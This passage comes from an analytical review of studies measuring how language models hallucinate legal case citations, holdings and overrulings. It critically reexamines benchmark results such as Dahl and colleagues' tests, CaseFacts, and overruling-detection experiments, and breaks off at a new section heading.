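The models seem to do best at confirming that a case exists. However, every case in the main test was real, so a model that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect score. In their appendix, Dahl and colleagues asked the same question about invented cases with plausible party names and a citation in the right form, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262. This table puts the two zero-shot tests side by side, again in the order Supreme Court / appeals courts / trial courts:

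| Model | "Yes" to real cases (%) | "Yes" to invented cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.6 / 76.3 / 82.6 | 0 / 3.4 / 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6 / 99.7 / 99.9 | 66.1 / 79.9 / 96.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 94.6 / 97.5 / 98.4 | 17.1 / 67.4 / 70.6 |
| Llama 2 | 69.7 / 84.3 / 76.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

GPT-3.5 scored best on real cases, but it accepted nearly every invented trial-court case, so its "yes" was almost no evidence that a case was real. Lawyers who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether a case was real were often using this model. PaLM 2 was better at rejecting invented Supreme Court cases, but it accepted about two-thirds of invented lower-court cases.

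GPT-4 accepted roughly four in five real cases and almost no invented ones, so it could clearly tell the two groups apart. Dahl and colleagues think that GPT-4 and Llama 2 did well on invented cases only because they tend to deny that any case exists, but this doesn't fit GPT-4's results. It is harder to say whether GPT-4 remembered the real cases. Llama 2's zero-shot results look just as good, even though it got almost every citation and author wrong, which suggests that something about the invented names made them recognizable as fake. A company called SolarFlare Technologies, for example, sounds more recent than most litigants in a sample that goes back to 1794. An invented case with ordinary names, like Varghese, might have been much harder to reject.

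GPT-4 also answered "no" about one time in five when asked whether a real case existed. For someone checking a citation, that answer was a reason to look the case up, but it did not prove the case was invented.

### How abstentions lower the error rate

Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions as non-hallucinations, and say that abstentions were generally rare and did not substantively affect their findings. Abstentions were rare for most tasks, but GPT-4 abstained far more often when asked for citations, as did both OpenAI models when asked for quotations.

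In the few-shot condition, GPT-4's error rate on citations was lowest for the trial courts, at 27.0%, and highest for the Supreme Court, at 68.9%. The trial-court rate was low because GPT-4 declined to answer 72.9% of those questions. It answered only 0.1% of them correctly, so the trial-court citations it did offer were almost always wrong. It gave the right citation for about 0.5% of appeals court cases and 13.6% of Supreme Court cases.

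A model can have a low hallucination rate because it answers questions about cases correctly or because it declines to answer them. Readers can tell which only if the share of correct answers is reported separately.

In the quotation task, this caution depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples, GPT-4 declined to quote from 99.9% of appeals court and trial court opinions. When the prompt included examples of successful quotations, it declined only 36.3% of the time for appeals courts and 25.7% for trial courts, and its hallucination rate rose from 0.1% to 63.7% and 74.3%, respectively. GPT-3.5 went from refusing almost every time to a 100% error rate. Dahl and colleagues report no substantial differences overall between prompts with and without examples, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

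On the quotation task in the few-shot condition, GPT-4's errors and abstentions add up to 100% at every level of court, so it quoted at most a handful of the 5,000 Supreme Court cases correctly. That seems too few, since its training text must have repeated the famous lines of famous opinions many times. The program that compared quotations with opinions may have been stricter than the researchers intended, so the quotation row is probably the least reliable in the table.

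### Differences by court, region, fame and age

Dahl and colleagues report that error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court, higher for appeals courts and highest for trial courts. The Supreme Court's advantage is real, but the gap between appeals courts and trial courts comes largely from the task of naming the court, which had 94 possible answers for trial courts and 13 for appeals courts. Five other tasks with known answers covered all three levels: existence, citation, author, quotation and cited precedent. On these, GPT-3.5's few-shot error rate averages 68% for the Supreme Court, 78% for the appeals courts and 77% for the trial courts. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also each did about as badly on appeals courts as on trial courts.

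GPT-4's average on the same five tasks falls from 67% to 63% and then 58%, mostly because of its abstentions on citations. Correct answers are a better measure of what it knew. It named the right author for about 20% of Supreme Court opinions, 4% of appeals court opinions and 8% of trial court opinions.

Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbours, and on the Second, Third and First Circuits in the north-east. They did worst on the circuits in the middle of the country and, surprisingly, on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers often consider the most influential. The differences were modest, as the scale on Dahl and colleagues' map runs only from about 68% to 76%. The comparison leaves out cases from before 1982 because the newest circuit was created that year.

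A case's prominence had a larger effect on error rates. The researchers measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases with PageRank, which scores a case higher when many other cases cite it, especially widely cited ones. Error rates fell as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The improvement was therefore mostly limited to the top tenth of Supreme Court cases, which are a tiny fraction of all American decisions.

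The models also made more errors on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases than on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice. The newer cases were probably harder because later courts and commentators had written less about them. The opinions were not too recent to be in the training text, since the sample stopped in 2015, years before any of the four models finished training. *Engel v. Vitale*, the 1962 school-prayer decision, is famous and comes from the period with the fewest errors, so someone who tested a model on it would have greatly overestimated the model's memory for case law.

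### Checking 300 holdings by hand

Liu and colleagues later used Westlaw to check 300 of the model-written holdings that Dahl and colleagues had published, each about a different case. They wanted real examples of models misdescribing cases for a test set of citation errors. They could confirm only 42 of the holdings as correct. If the other 258 were all wrong, the error rate was 86%.

The published data held 1,494 entries about the 300 cases, from all four models. Liu and colleagues picked one entry per case, favouring those in which the model had not contradicted itself, to get a more even mix of right and wrong answers. This gave them 115 consistent entries and 185 contradictory ones. A random draw would have contained far fewer consistent entries, because contradiction rates in the original experiment averaged about 82% across the four models and three levels of court. Consistent answers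 are more likely to be right, so it would probably have contained fewer than 42 correct answers out of 300.

The 86% combines answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2, so it is not an error rate for either model. The two models' error rates may have differed widely, and Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the 300 answers came from each. The figure also depends on how strictly they judged loosely worded holdings.

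The check does help with the doubt about contradictions as a measure. The original method missed many errors here, although in principle the contradiction rate could exceed the share of false answers. Even if all 42 correct holdings were among the 115 consistent entries, the other 73 (63%) would still be not correct. For these models, giving the same answer twice was weak evidence that the answer was right.

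### Invented citations in drafts

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment on newer models, which is the best evidence on whether this problem has gone away. They took court filings that contained fabricated citations, worked out what prompts might have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight models. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point, from a GPT-3.5 model of late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. One prompt listed facts about a woman's finances and asked for an objection, on her behalf, to a judge's refusal to let her sue without paying court fees.

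The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no real case or if it belonged to a case with another name. For instance, one citation gave 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

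About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate dropped to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the GPT-4o release of August 2024 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.001). These rates cover only invented and mismatched citations, so they exclude real cases cited for something the court never said.

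It is not clear why the rate went back up. Newer models put more citations in each document and draw on a wider range of cases, and less familiar cases are easier to get wrong. Obscurity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the model that cited the most obscure cases was a version of GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o family had the lowest hallucination rate. The typical case that version cited had 105 citations from other cases. The rates could also be higher than for legal drafting in general, because all 92 prompts came from filings in which some model had already made errors.

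At an error rate of 6.57% per citation, a draft with 15 citations would contain about one bad citation on average. If the errors were independent, about 64% of such drafts would have at least one, compared with 17% at GPT-4o's rate of 1.23%.

GPT-4's 58% and GPT-5.1's 6.57% measure different things, so they don't show that errors fell by nine-tenths in two years. Dahl and colleagues chose the cases at random, while a model writing a brief chooses its own and can stick to cases it has memorized. The 58% also includes wrong authors and misquoted passages, which Liu and colleagues did not check.

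The choice of cases can greatly change a model's measured error rate. A model that knows the citations of 1,000 famous cases out of 100,000, and never admits ignorance, would be wrong 99% of the time when asked for the citation of a random case. The same model would have an error rate of 5% in a brief that cited 19 of the famous cases and one invented case. Something similar happened with GPT-3.5. When Dahl and colleagues gave it the names of random cases, its citation was wrong for 64.1% of Supreme Court cases and more than 90% of lower-court cases. In the drafts, slightly later versions of GPT-3.5 got only about a quarter of their citations wrong, but they cited mostly landmark cases, which had been cited a median of over 500 times.

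Checking a claim is closer to answering the random question, because the claim determines the case and the model can't swap it for one it knows better. So the low error rates from drafting are a poor guide to how well a model can check a citation someone else supplies.

### Precedents and statutes in Japan

Nearly all of this evidence is American. One exception is *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question under three conditions, producing 189 answers in total.

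A law graduate then checked the answers and marked as a hallucination every mention of a law or precedent that did not match the real one. Hallucinations made up 295 of the 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) and 381 of the 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). The difference fits the idea that models remember best what their training text repeats most, since a section of the Civil Code probably appears in far more documents than a typical court decision.

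In one of the three conditions, however, the prompt included the text of the relevant statutes, so some of the correct mentions of laws did not come from memory. This does not explain the whole gap in error rates between laws and precedents. The answers in that condition contained 1,074 mentions of laws and precedents. Even if all of them had been correct mentions of laws, the error rate for laws in the other two conditions would have been 381 out of 1,501, or 25%, still far below the rate for precedents.

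The 66.9% may reflect o3 more than the other two models, because o3 produced 539 of the 676 hallucinations. It mentioned far more legal sources and got 30% of them wrong, compared with 11% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for Claude 3 Opus. However, Choi and colleagues do not break down the precedents by model. Despite o3's errors, the law professors who graded the essays gave it much higher marks than GPT-4o. Only one person marked the hallucinations, so there is no way to tell how often a second lawyer would have disagreed.

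None of these experiments gives an error rate for the models that people use now. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, was a year old by late 2026. The closest substitute is Demir's citation-only test, but in that test the models picked a holding from a list rather than stating one.

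## Whether models know that a case has been overruled

A model can state a holding correctly and still be wrong about current law, because a later court may have overruled the case. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court held that when a statute is ambiguous, judges must accept a reasonable interpretation by the federal agency that administers it. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to interpret such statutes for themselves.

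Suppose a user asks a model to check the claim that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Nothing in the 1984 *Chevron* opinion shows that the claim is now false. The model must have learned from other texts about *Loper Bright*, which overruled *Chevron*, and must connect the two cases.

The older texts are also misleading, since forty years of legal writing describes *Chevron* as binding. Even a model that has learned the new rule may accept the old one, as the models of Davidson and colleagues did with changed facts. *Loper Bright* is famous, so recent training text should mention it often, but some overrulings get only a few sentences in an opinion that few people discuss.

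A model could also mistake predictions for a ruling. Before June 2024, many lawyers expected the Court to abandon *Chevron*. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) sets out the rules of precedent in formal logic. Under those rules, only a higher court or, in some conditions, the same court can overrule a decision. A lower court must follow a precedent even if it expects a higher court to overrule it, so *Chevron* still bound every lower federal court in May 2024.

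When the Court overruled *Chevron*, it ended the general rule of deference but said that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under that rule remained precedents, including *Chevron*'s own ruling on the Clean Air Act. Citing *Chevron* for that ruling may therefore still be correct, even though citing it for deference is wrong about current law. A model that has stored only the fact that *Chevron* was overruled can't tell these claims apart.

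### Changes after the training cutoff

A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in early 2024 would get the *Chevron* claim wrong however good its memory was, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024. From memory alone, a model can at most establish that a case was still law at its cutoff.

The clearest experiments on this problem use statutes. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions about German law with a language model's help and had experts validate them. In one example, a tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease in February 2025. The objection is valid because an amendment that took effect in January 2025 removed the need for a signed letter. A model trained only on the earlier version would answer that it is invalid. Prior and colleagues found that when the answer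 depended on amendments made after the cutoff, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did much worse if they had to work from memory.

They also tested the opposite mistake, applying the newer rule to events that the older one governs. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that August would have allowed it. Even the strongest models in the study often applied the newer rule on such questions. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) reports the same preference for newer law. All the models it tested scored above 80% on abstract questions about which version of a law applies, but they often failed to apply that knowledge to the facts of a case.

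The comparison with precedents is loose, because new statutes often govern only later events, while American courts generally apply a new precedent to pending cases. But a model could make the same mistake with claims about the past. For example, a model that has learned about *Loper Bright* might wrongly reject the true claim "In 2010, federal courts deferred to agencies under *Chevron*."

### Recalling the year of an overruling

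Dahl and colleagues gave their four models the names and citations of 279 Supreme Court cases that the Court had explicitly overruled, and asked for the year each was overruled. Only the exact year counted as correct. In a separate task, they asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed or disagreed. The table gives the percentage of answers they counted as wrong, first zero-shot and then few-shot.

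| Model | Year of overruling | Agree or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.0 / 72.5 | 46.1 / 44.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 / 97.6 | 50.0 / 45.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.8 / 87.0 | 46.6 / 45.3 |
| Llama 2 | 97.2 / 98.4 | 50.0 / 50.0 |

Examples lowered GPT-4's error rate from 81.0% to 72.5%, but only because it sometimes declined to answer. In the zero-shot condition, it never abstained and gave the right year for 19.0% of the cases. In the few-shot condition, it abstained on 8.9% and gave the right year for 18.6%, so its knowledge did not improve.

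Training cutoffs can explain very few of these errors, because the list of cases runs from 1810 to 2022. The models had most likely been trained on text about nearly all of the overrulings but could not produce the date.

Still, the task is an imperfect test of whether a model knows that a case is no longer law. The question "What year was this case overruled?" presupposes that a court has overruled it. A model that knows which decision overruled the case but misses the year by one would be marked wrong despite knowing what matters most. A model might also give the right year but be unable to recognize, without the prompt, that the case had been overruled. The models often gave a year for cases that no court had overruled, so giving a year is not good evidence of knowledge either.

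### Judging whether two cases agree

For the other task, Dahl and colleagues used 5,000 pairs in which one case cited the other. They took the answers from Shepard's, a commercial service whose editors label how later courts treat a case, and left out pairs with neutral or ambiguous labels. The cases agreed in 2,839 pairs and disagreed in 2,161. One example in the few-shot prompt paired *Brown v. Board of Education* with *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the decision that had allowed racial segregation, and gave the answer "disagree".

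A coin toss would be wrong half the time. A program that answered "agree" for every pair would be wrong on 2,161 of the 5,000 pairs, or 43.2%. That is lower than every error rate in the table, which would mean that all four models did worse than this program.

However, the rates in the table are probably not simple shares of wrong answers. Llama 2's error rate is exactly 50.0% with a standard error of zero, which suggests that it gave the same answer every time. If so, a simple share would have been 43.2% or 56.8% with this mix of pairs. The 50% figure makes sense if the researchers averaged the error rates for the two groups of pairs, since always answering "agree" gives 0% errors on one group and 100% on the other.

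If so, the right comparison is 50%, and GPT-4's 44.9% is about five percentage points better. With a standard error of 0.7 points, the difference is unlikely to be luck, but it is far too small to rely on. Dahl and colleagues also describe the results as little better than random guessing.

Some of the errors may come from the question itself. Two opinions can agree on one point and conflict on another, and a court can disagree with a precedent without overruling it. A low score therefore shows that these models knew little about how cases relate to each other, but it doesn't measure how many overrulings they missed.

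### Finding the overruled case in an opinion

A related test gave more recent models the text of the relevant opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, took 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from the Constitution Annotated, a reference work that lists the decisions the Court has explicitly overruled. They downloaded the full text of each overruling case, including any dissents. The median length was 17,607 words.

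They set three tasks:

- Identification: which case or cases did this decision overrule?
- Verification: did this decision overrule that earlier case? The answer was always "true".
- Reversed verification: did the earlier case overrule the later one? The answer was always "false".

In both verification tasks the model could also answer "unknown". The prompt contained the overruling opinion in all three tasks, so none of them tests memory alone. These are the percentages of correct answers:

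| Model | Identification | Verification | Reversed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe three types of error in the identification task. Sometimes a model found only one of several overruled cases. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), for example, overruled two precedents on evidence about murder victims and their families, and one answer left out one of them, *Booth v. Maryland*. Other times a model picked a case that the opinion cited but did not overrule, or one that the opinion never mentioned. For example, when asked which case *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled, Flash-Lite named a case from 1925.

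Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the overruled case in 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling in only 100, although verification should have been easier because the prompt named the overruled case. In at least 73 pairs, it found the overruled case but did not confirm that the Court had overruled it. It answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it wrongly answered "false" for 55 pairs. For someone checking whether a precedent is still good, "unknown" is the safer mistake, because "false" implies that the decision left the precedent standing.

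The high scores on reversed verification mean little, because a model can tell from the dates alone that a 1987 case did not overrule a 1991 case. The study also has no pairs in which a later case cites an earlier one and leaves it in force, so it can't measure how often a model would declare a valid precedent overruled.

Qwen3's 2.1% is surprisingly low for a leading model that had the answer in its prompt. A technical fault might partly explain the result, although Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

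Some models did much worse on older decisions. GPT-5 identified the overruled case in 82.5% of pairs from 1954 onwards, 53.8% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3% of those from 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined less, from 74.7% to 72.3% and then 64.7%. The earliest period has just 17 pairs, so the two models' scores there represent 6 and 11 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training data that is mostly modern. Memorization may also have contributed. A model that has memorized a famous modern overruling can name the overruled case without finding the passage, so the scores for recent decisions may overstate how well the models identify overrulings from the text.

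### How CaseFacts labels a claim "overruled"

CaseFacts, the set of everyday claims about Supreme Court decisions, tests whether models can recognise overruled law from memory. Its results depend on whether the "overruled" labels are right, and Putta and colleagues produced most of those labels automatically.

The researchers began with summaries of 3,299 cases from Oyez, an online archive of the Supreme Court, and had a language model turn each summary into short general claims. To find overrulings, they looked for claims from different cases that contradicted each other. Checking every pair would have taken more than 25 million comparisons, so they measured how similar the claims were in meaning and kept 199,203 pairs in the range of similarity where contradictions were most common. A second model judged 1,946 of these pairs to be contradictory.

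The same model then received the dates and summaries of both cases and decided whether one had overruled the other, with instructions to treat them as consistent where possible. Finally, the researchers checked the later case's disposition, meaning what the Court did with the lower court's judgment. They labelled the older claim "overruled" only if the disposition was a suitable one, such as "reversed" or "remanded" (sent back to the lower court).

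This filter doesn't show that a precedent was overruled, because the Court can reverse a lower court's judgment without overruling any precedent, as it did in *Engel v. Vitale*. The Court reverses or sends back most of the cases it hears, so the filter lets most false matches through. For example, a model might wrongly claim that a decision allowing police to search a car without a warrant overruled an earlier case requiring a warrant to search a home. The filter would approve this error if the later decision reversed a lower court.

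The filter can also reject real overrulings. In *Payne*, the Court overruled two of its precedents but affirmed the judgment of the Tennessee Supreme Court. If the filter accepts only reversals and remands, it excludes *Payne*. Checking each pair against the Constitution Annotated would have been a better test, at least for explicit overrulings.

The number of "overruled" labels in CaseFacts is another reason to doubt them. It has 500 claims with that label, 457 for training and 43 for testing. Before the comparison across cases, Putta and colleagues had 7,583 claims from 3,299 Oyez cases, or about 2.3 per case. At that rate, 500 claims would come from more than 200 overruled cases, even if every claim from those cases received the label. Dahl and colleagues had only 279 overruled cases from the Court's entire history, and the Oyez cases are a fraction of all its decisions. Some of the labels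 may therefore be on claims from precedents that the Court only narrowed or left unchanged.

Human reviewers removed some of the weak claims from the test set. They approved 44 of 59 "overruled" claims, which Putta and colleagues report as 74%. The approval rates for "supported" and "refuted" claims were 91% and 90%. Reviewers could also reject a claim for being unclear or for identifying a case, so the 15 rejected claims may not all have been wrong about an overruling. The training claims did not go through this review.

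The 43 test claims are too few for precise results. If a model got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. These claims also have little effect on the overall score. A model that never answered "overruled" could still reach 91.4% by getting everything else right. GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 60% from memory is therefore almost no evidence of whether it recognises overruled law.

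### Recognising the words of an overruling

A model can score high on an "overruling" task without knowing which cases have been overruled. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for language models, has a task of this name in which the model only has to judge whether a given passage overrules an earlier decision. *RAFT* (2021), a set of text classification tasks, includes a similar one and defines an overruling sentence as one that nullifies an earlier decision as a precedent, through a valid statute or a ruling by the same or a higher court.

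A model could correctly label the sentence "We now overrule *Smith v. Jones*" without having heard of *Smith*. Someone checking a claim about *Smith* starts instead with the old case and needs to find out whether such a sentence exists. *RAFT*'s definition also mentions statutes, but CaseFacts has no way to label a holding that Congress later displaced by statute.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, gave four models a harder classification task. The models had to identify how a later opinion had treated an earlier case, using 239 examples that the legal researcher Paul Hellyer had annotated. The treatments included overruling the earlier case, criticising it, and "distinguishing" it, which means finding that it doesn't apply because the facts are different.

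Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the five broad categories, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the detailed labels, at 67.7%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65.3% on the broad categories. That answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 examples.

The models were weaker at recognising the treatments that matter most. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 21 of the 30 cases that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated. GPT-5-mini recognised 13 of 18 where the later opinion noted that another decision had already overruled the case, but only 2 of 6 where the later opinion itself overruled the case. Six examples are too few to estimate how often it would miss a direct overruling in practice.

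The task can require subtle distinctions. In an opinion citing *Kail v. Heckler*, the court rejected a party's overly broad reading of the case, and the model mistook this for a narrowing of *Kail* itself. Demir and Canbaz describe the input as selected paragraphs in one place and as the full opinion in another, so it is unclear how much text the models saw. Finding the relevant passage in a long opinion would have made the task considerably harder.

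### What a citator adds

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still law. A citator is a database that lists later decisions citing a case and labels how they treated it. The main American ones are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Their editors read new opinions and mark cases that later courts have criticised or overruled, often with coloured flags.

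A citator can include decisions from after a model's training cutoff. It also links an old case to later ones, so a lawyer who looks up *Chevron* can find *Loper Bright* without having heard of it. The lawyer can then read which part of *Chevron* the Court overruled and which rulings it left in place.

Citators make mistakes too. Demir and Canbaz cite studies from 2000 and 2018 in which citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. Ten of their own 239 examples were cases that a citator had wrongly flagged as negative. A missing flag therefore doesn't prove that a case is still law, but it does reflect a search of later decisions. A model that recalls no overruling may never have learned of it. When a citator does show a flag, the user can check it by reading the later opinion.

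## Asking for a verdict without the opinion: what models answer

Most of the tests so far asked models for particular facts, such as a citation or the year a case was overruled, but someone checking a claim wants a verdict on the whole statement. Putta and colleagues tested this in CaseFacts by having one model judge the same claims twice, once with a summary of the case and once from memory.

Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the 10,471 claims from the Oyez case summaries. Its instructions were to write true statements in everyday language about what the law allows, without the case name or other identifying details, so any false claims at this stage were Qwen's mistakes.

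Google's Gemma 3 then compared each claim with its summary. The prompt told Gemma to use the summary alone and to label a claim "consistent" only if the summary supported it. Putta and colleagues discarded the claims that failed. As a side experiment, they repeated the check on all 10,471 claims without the summaries and told Gemma to rely on its internal knowledge.

| Gemma's answer | With the summary | From memory |
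|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 8,987 (85.8%) | 5,964 (57.0%) |
| Inconsistent | 1,484 (14.2%) | 491 (4.7%) |
| Unusable | 0 | 4,016 (38.4%) |

### What the memory prompt asked

With the memory prompt, Gemma had to judge whether a claim was consistent "with the details of the case", but neither the prompt nor the claim named the case. Gemma first had to work out which of thousands of Supreme Court decisions the claim came from. This is easy for a claim about official prayers in schools, but many claims fit more than one decision. Putta and colleagues later found 1,955 pairs of claims from different cases that overlapped in meaning.

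The prompt also included an instruction not to answer "consistent" if unsure or unfamiliar with the case. This is a sensible precaution against false acceptances, but the only other label was "inconsistent". Gemma therefore had to give the same answer whether a claim contradicted its memory of the case or it had no memory relevant to the claim. The 491 "inconsistent" answers could be a mixture of the two.

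The unusable answers did not follow the requested format, which was an explanation and a label in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Putta and colleagues suggest that Gemma may have broken the format because it lacked the information to decide. They note that it never did so when it had the summary, although the two prompts were very similar. This is plausible, since a model with no label for "I do not know" might write something other than a label.

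Other explanations fit the counts too. Gemma may have replied that the prompt did not identify the case, which would be reasonable and would reveal little about its memory. Or, without a summary, it may have written longer explanations containing quotation marks, which can make JSON unparseable. The prompt also let Gemma express doubt by answering "inconsistent", which it rarely did. Hesitation probably accounts for some of the 4,016 unusable answers, but only reading a sample of them would show how many.

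### A minimum rate of false acceptance

Gemma gave a usable verdict from memory on 6,455 claims, and 92% of those verdicts were "consistent". Most of the claims were true, so a high percentage is expected. Gemma had labelled 86% of all the claims "consistent" when given the summaries. How often it accepted the false claims matters more.

The totals don't show this directly, but they do allow a minimum estimate. Assume that unusable answers were equally common for true and false claims, and treat the 1,484 claims that failed the check against the summary as the false ones. The number of false claims among those Gemma judged from memory would then be about

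1,484 × 6,455 / 10,471 ≈ 915.

Gemma answered "inconsistent" only 491 times. Even if all of those answers were about false claims, it accepted the other 424 of the 915 false claims, or 46%. The actual rate was probably higher, because some of the 491 answers were presumably about true claims. If its verdicts were unrelated to whether a claim was true, it would have accepted about 92% of the false claims.

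This minimum depends heavily on the assumption about unusable answers. If Gemma gave unusable answers more often to false claims than to true ones, fewer than 915 false claims received a verdict. The minimum would fall to zero only if Gemma gave unusable answers to 67% of the false claims and 34% of the true ones. A difference that large seems unlikely, but the published totals do not rule it out.

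A claim counted as "false" here may still be good law, because Gemma labelled a claim "inconsistent" whenever the summary did not support it. Suppose Qwen had read the summary of *Engel v. Vitale* and written that public schools may not arrange prayers at graduation ceremonies. The summary would not support this, but the Court reached that result in *Lee v. Weisman*. A model that accepted the claim from memory would be right about the law, but its answer would count as a false acceptance in the arithmetic above.

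Models may also err in the other direction. *Know Your Limits* (2026) examined how language models reason about legal texts supplied in the prompt. For every model and method, the most common error was to decide that a statement followed from the text when the text left it open. The models filled the gap with their own assumptions. Human annotators also disagreed mostly about whether a statement followed from the text or was left open.

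If Gemma made the same mistake with the summaries, some of the 8,987 claims it passed were unsupported, which would raise the minimum. For example, with 2,000 unsupported claims instead of 1,484, the minimum would be 60%. Putta and colleagues tested Gemma's check on the 500 claims in their final test set and found it correct for 487. But human reviewers had already approved those claims, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the original 10,471.

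The reliability of a "consistent" verdict also depends on what share of the claims are false. On the most favourable reading, Gemma accepted every true claim it judged and 46% of the false ones, so about 7% of the claims it accepted in this experiment were false. At the same rates, if a lawyer gave it 100 doubtful claims, half of them false, it would accept the 50 true ones and 23 false ones, and nearly a third of its "consistent" verdicts would be wrong.

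### GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 claims

Gemma judged claims that were meant to be true. For the main test, Putta and colleagues added deliberately false claims, which Qwen wrote as plausible statements contradicting true ones. The first versions averaged 212 characters and often contained conditions beginning with "unless", which could have revealed that they were false. A second rewrite removed the conditions and cut the average to 108 characters, close to the length of the true claims.

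The rewriting made the false claims harder to spot from their style, but it may have made some of them less clearly false. For instance, "Police may search a home without a warrant" is false as a general rule but true in some emergencies. A model might have answered "supported" because of such exceptions.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged 500 claims that two people had reviewed. Of these, 280 were "supported", 177 "refuted" and 43 "overruled", a label that has its own problems. GPT-4o judged them once from memory and once with web search. It also had to name the cases that justified its verdict. Putta and colleagues computed three scores:

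- Verdict accuracy is the share of claims that received the right label.
- The evidence score is the share of the correct cases that the model named. It drops to zero if fewer than half of the correct cases are among the first five names.
- The verdict score multiplies the other two for each claim, so a right verdict based on the wrong case earns nothing.

| Score | From memory | With web search |
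|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| Evidence score | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Verdict score | 0.185 | 0.169 |

GPT-4o's accuracy of 60% is only slightly higher than the 56% a program would score by answering "supported" every time, a difference of 300 correct answers to 280. With 500 claims, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The overall figure also doesn't show how many of the 177 refuted claims GPT-4o accepted, which is what someone checking a claim would most want to know.

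The prompt gave GPT-4o no way to abstain. It included the instruction "Do not guess", but the next sentence was an instruction to give a best estimate if unsure. The 60% therefore includes both remembered answers and forced guesses.

The three scores give some idea of how large each part was. Suppose, for simplicity, that every claim has exactly one correct case, so that the evidence score for a claim is either 0 or 1. Working from memory, GPT-4o then named the right case for 23.2% of the claims, and for 18.5% it also gave the right verdict. Its accuracy when it named the right case was therefore

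0.185 / 0.232 ≈ 80%.

For the rest of the claims, it was

(0.600 − 0.185) / 0.768 ≈ 54%.

These figures are rough because some claims have more than one correct case. But they suggest that GPT-4o did reasonably well when it could identify the case, and little better than always giving the same answer when it could not. Part of the difference may be that the cases it identified were famous, which makes their holdings easier to remember.

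GPT-4o also had help identifying cases, because the prompt listed the names of all 3,299 cases in the dataset and included an instruction to cite only from that list. The model never had to produce a case name on its own, just as a model answering CaseHOLD never has to produce a holding. A user who types a claim into a chatbot supplies no such list, so the evidence score would probably be lower in ordinary use.

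Small search models did much better at finding the cases. Putta and colleagues tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which compares the meaning of a claim with that of each case summary. On average, its first five results included 54% of the correct cases before training on CaseFacts and 79% after. The comparison with GPT-4o is not exact, because the search model could use the summaries and GPT-4o had only the names. But it suggests that a program can feasibly identify a case from an everyday claim if it can search the material.

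### Why web search lowered the scores

Surprisingly, GPT-4o did worse on all three scores when it could search the web. Putta and colleagues attribute this to searches that sometimes returned cases outside the list of 3,299, or cases only loosely related to the claim. Cases outside the list earned no credit, even if they were real Supreme Court decisions that supported the verdict, so a lower evidence score doesn't necessarily mean that the model found worse cases.

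This does not explain the drop in verdict accuracy, which depends only on the label. The drop was 13 claims out of 500. Some claims will have gone from right to wrong when GPT-4o could search, and others from wrong to right. A net loss of 13 would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 44 claims had changed in total, and Putta and colleagues do not report how many did. Their results show that unrestricted search did not help GPT-4o on this test, but they are only weak evidence that it hurt. An earlier version of the paper reported higher figures, so comparisons with these results need to specify the version.

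### Questions that assume something false

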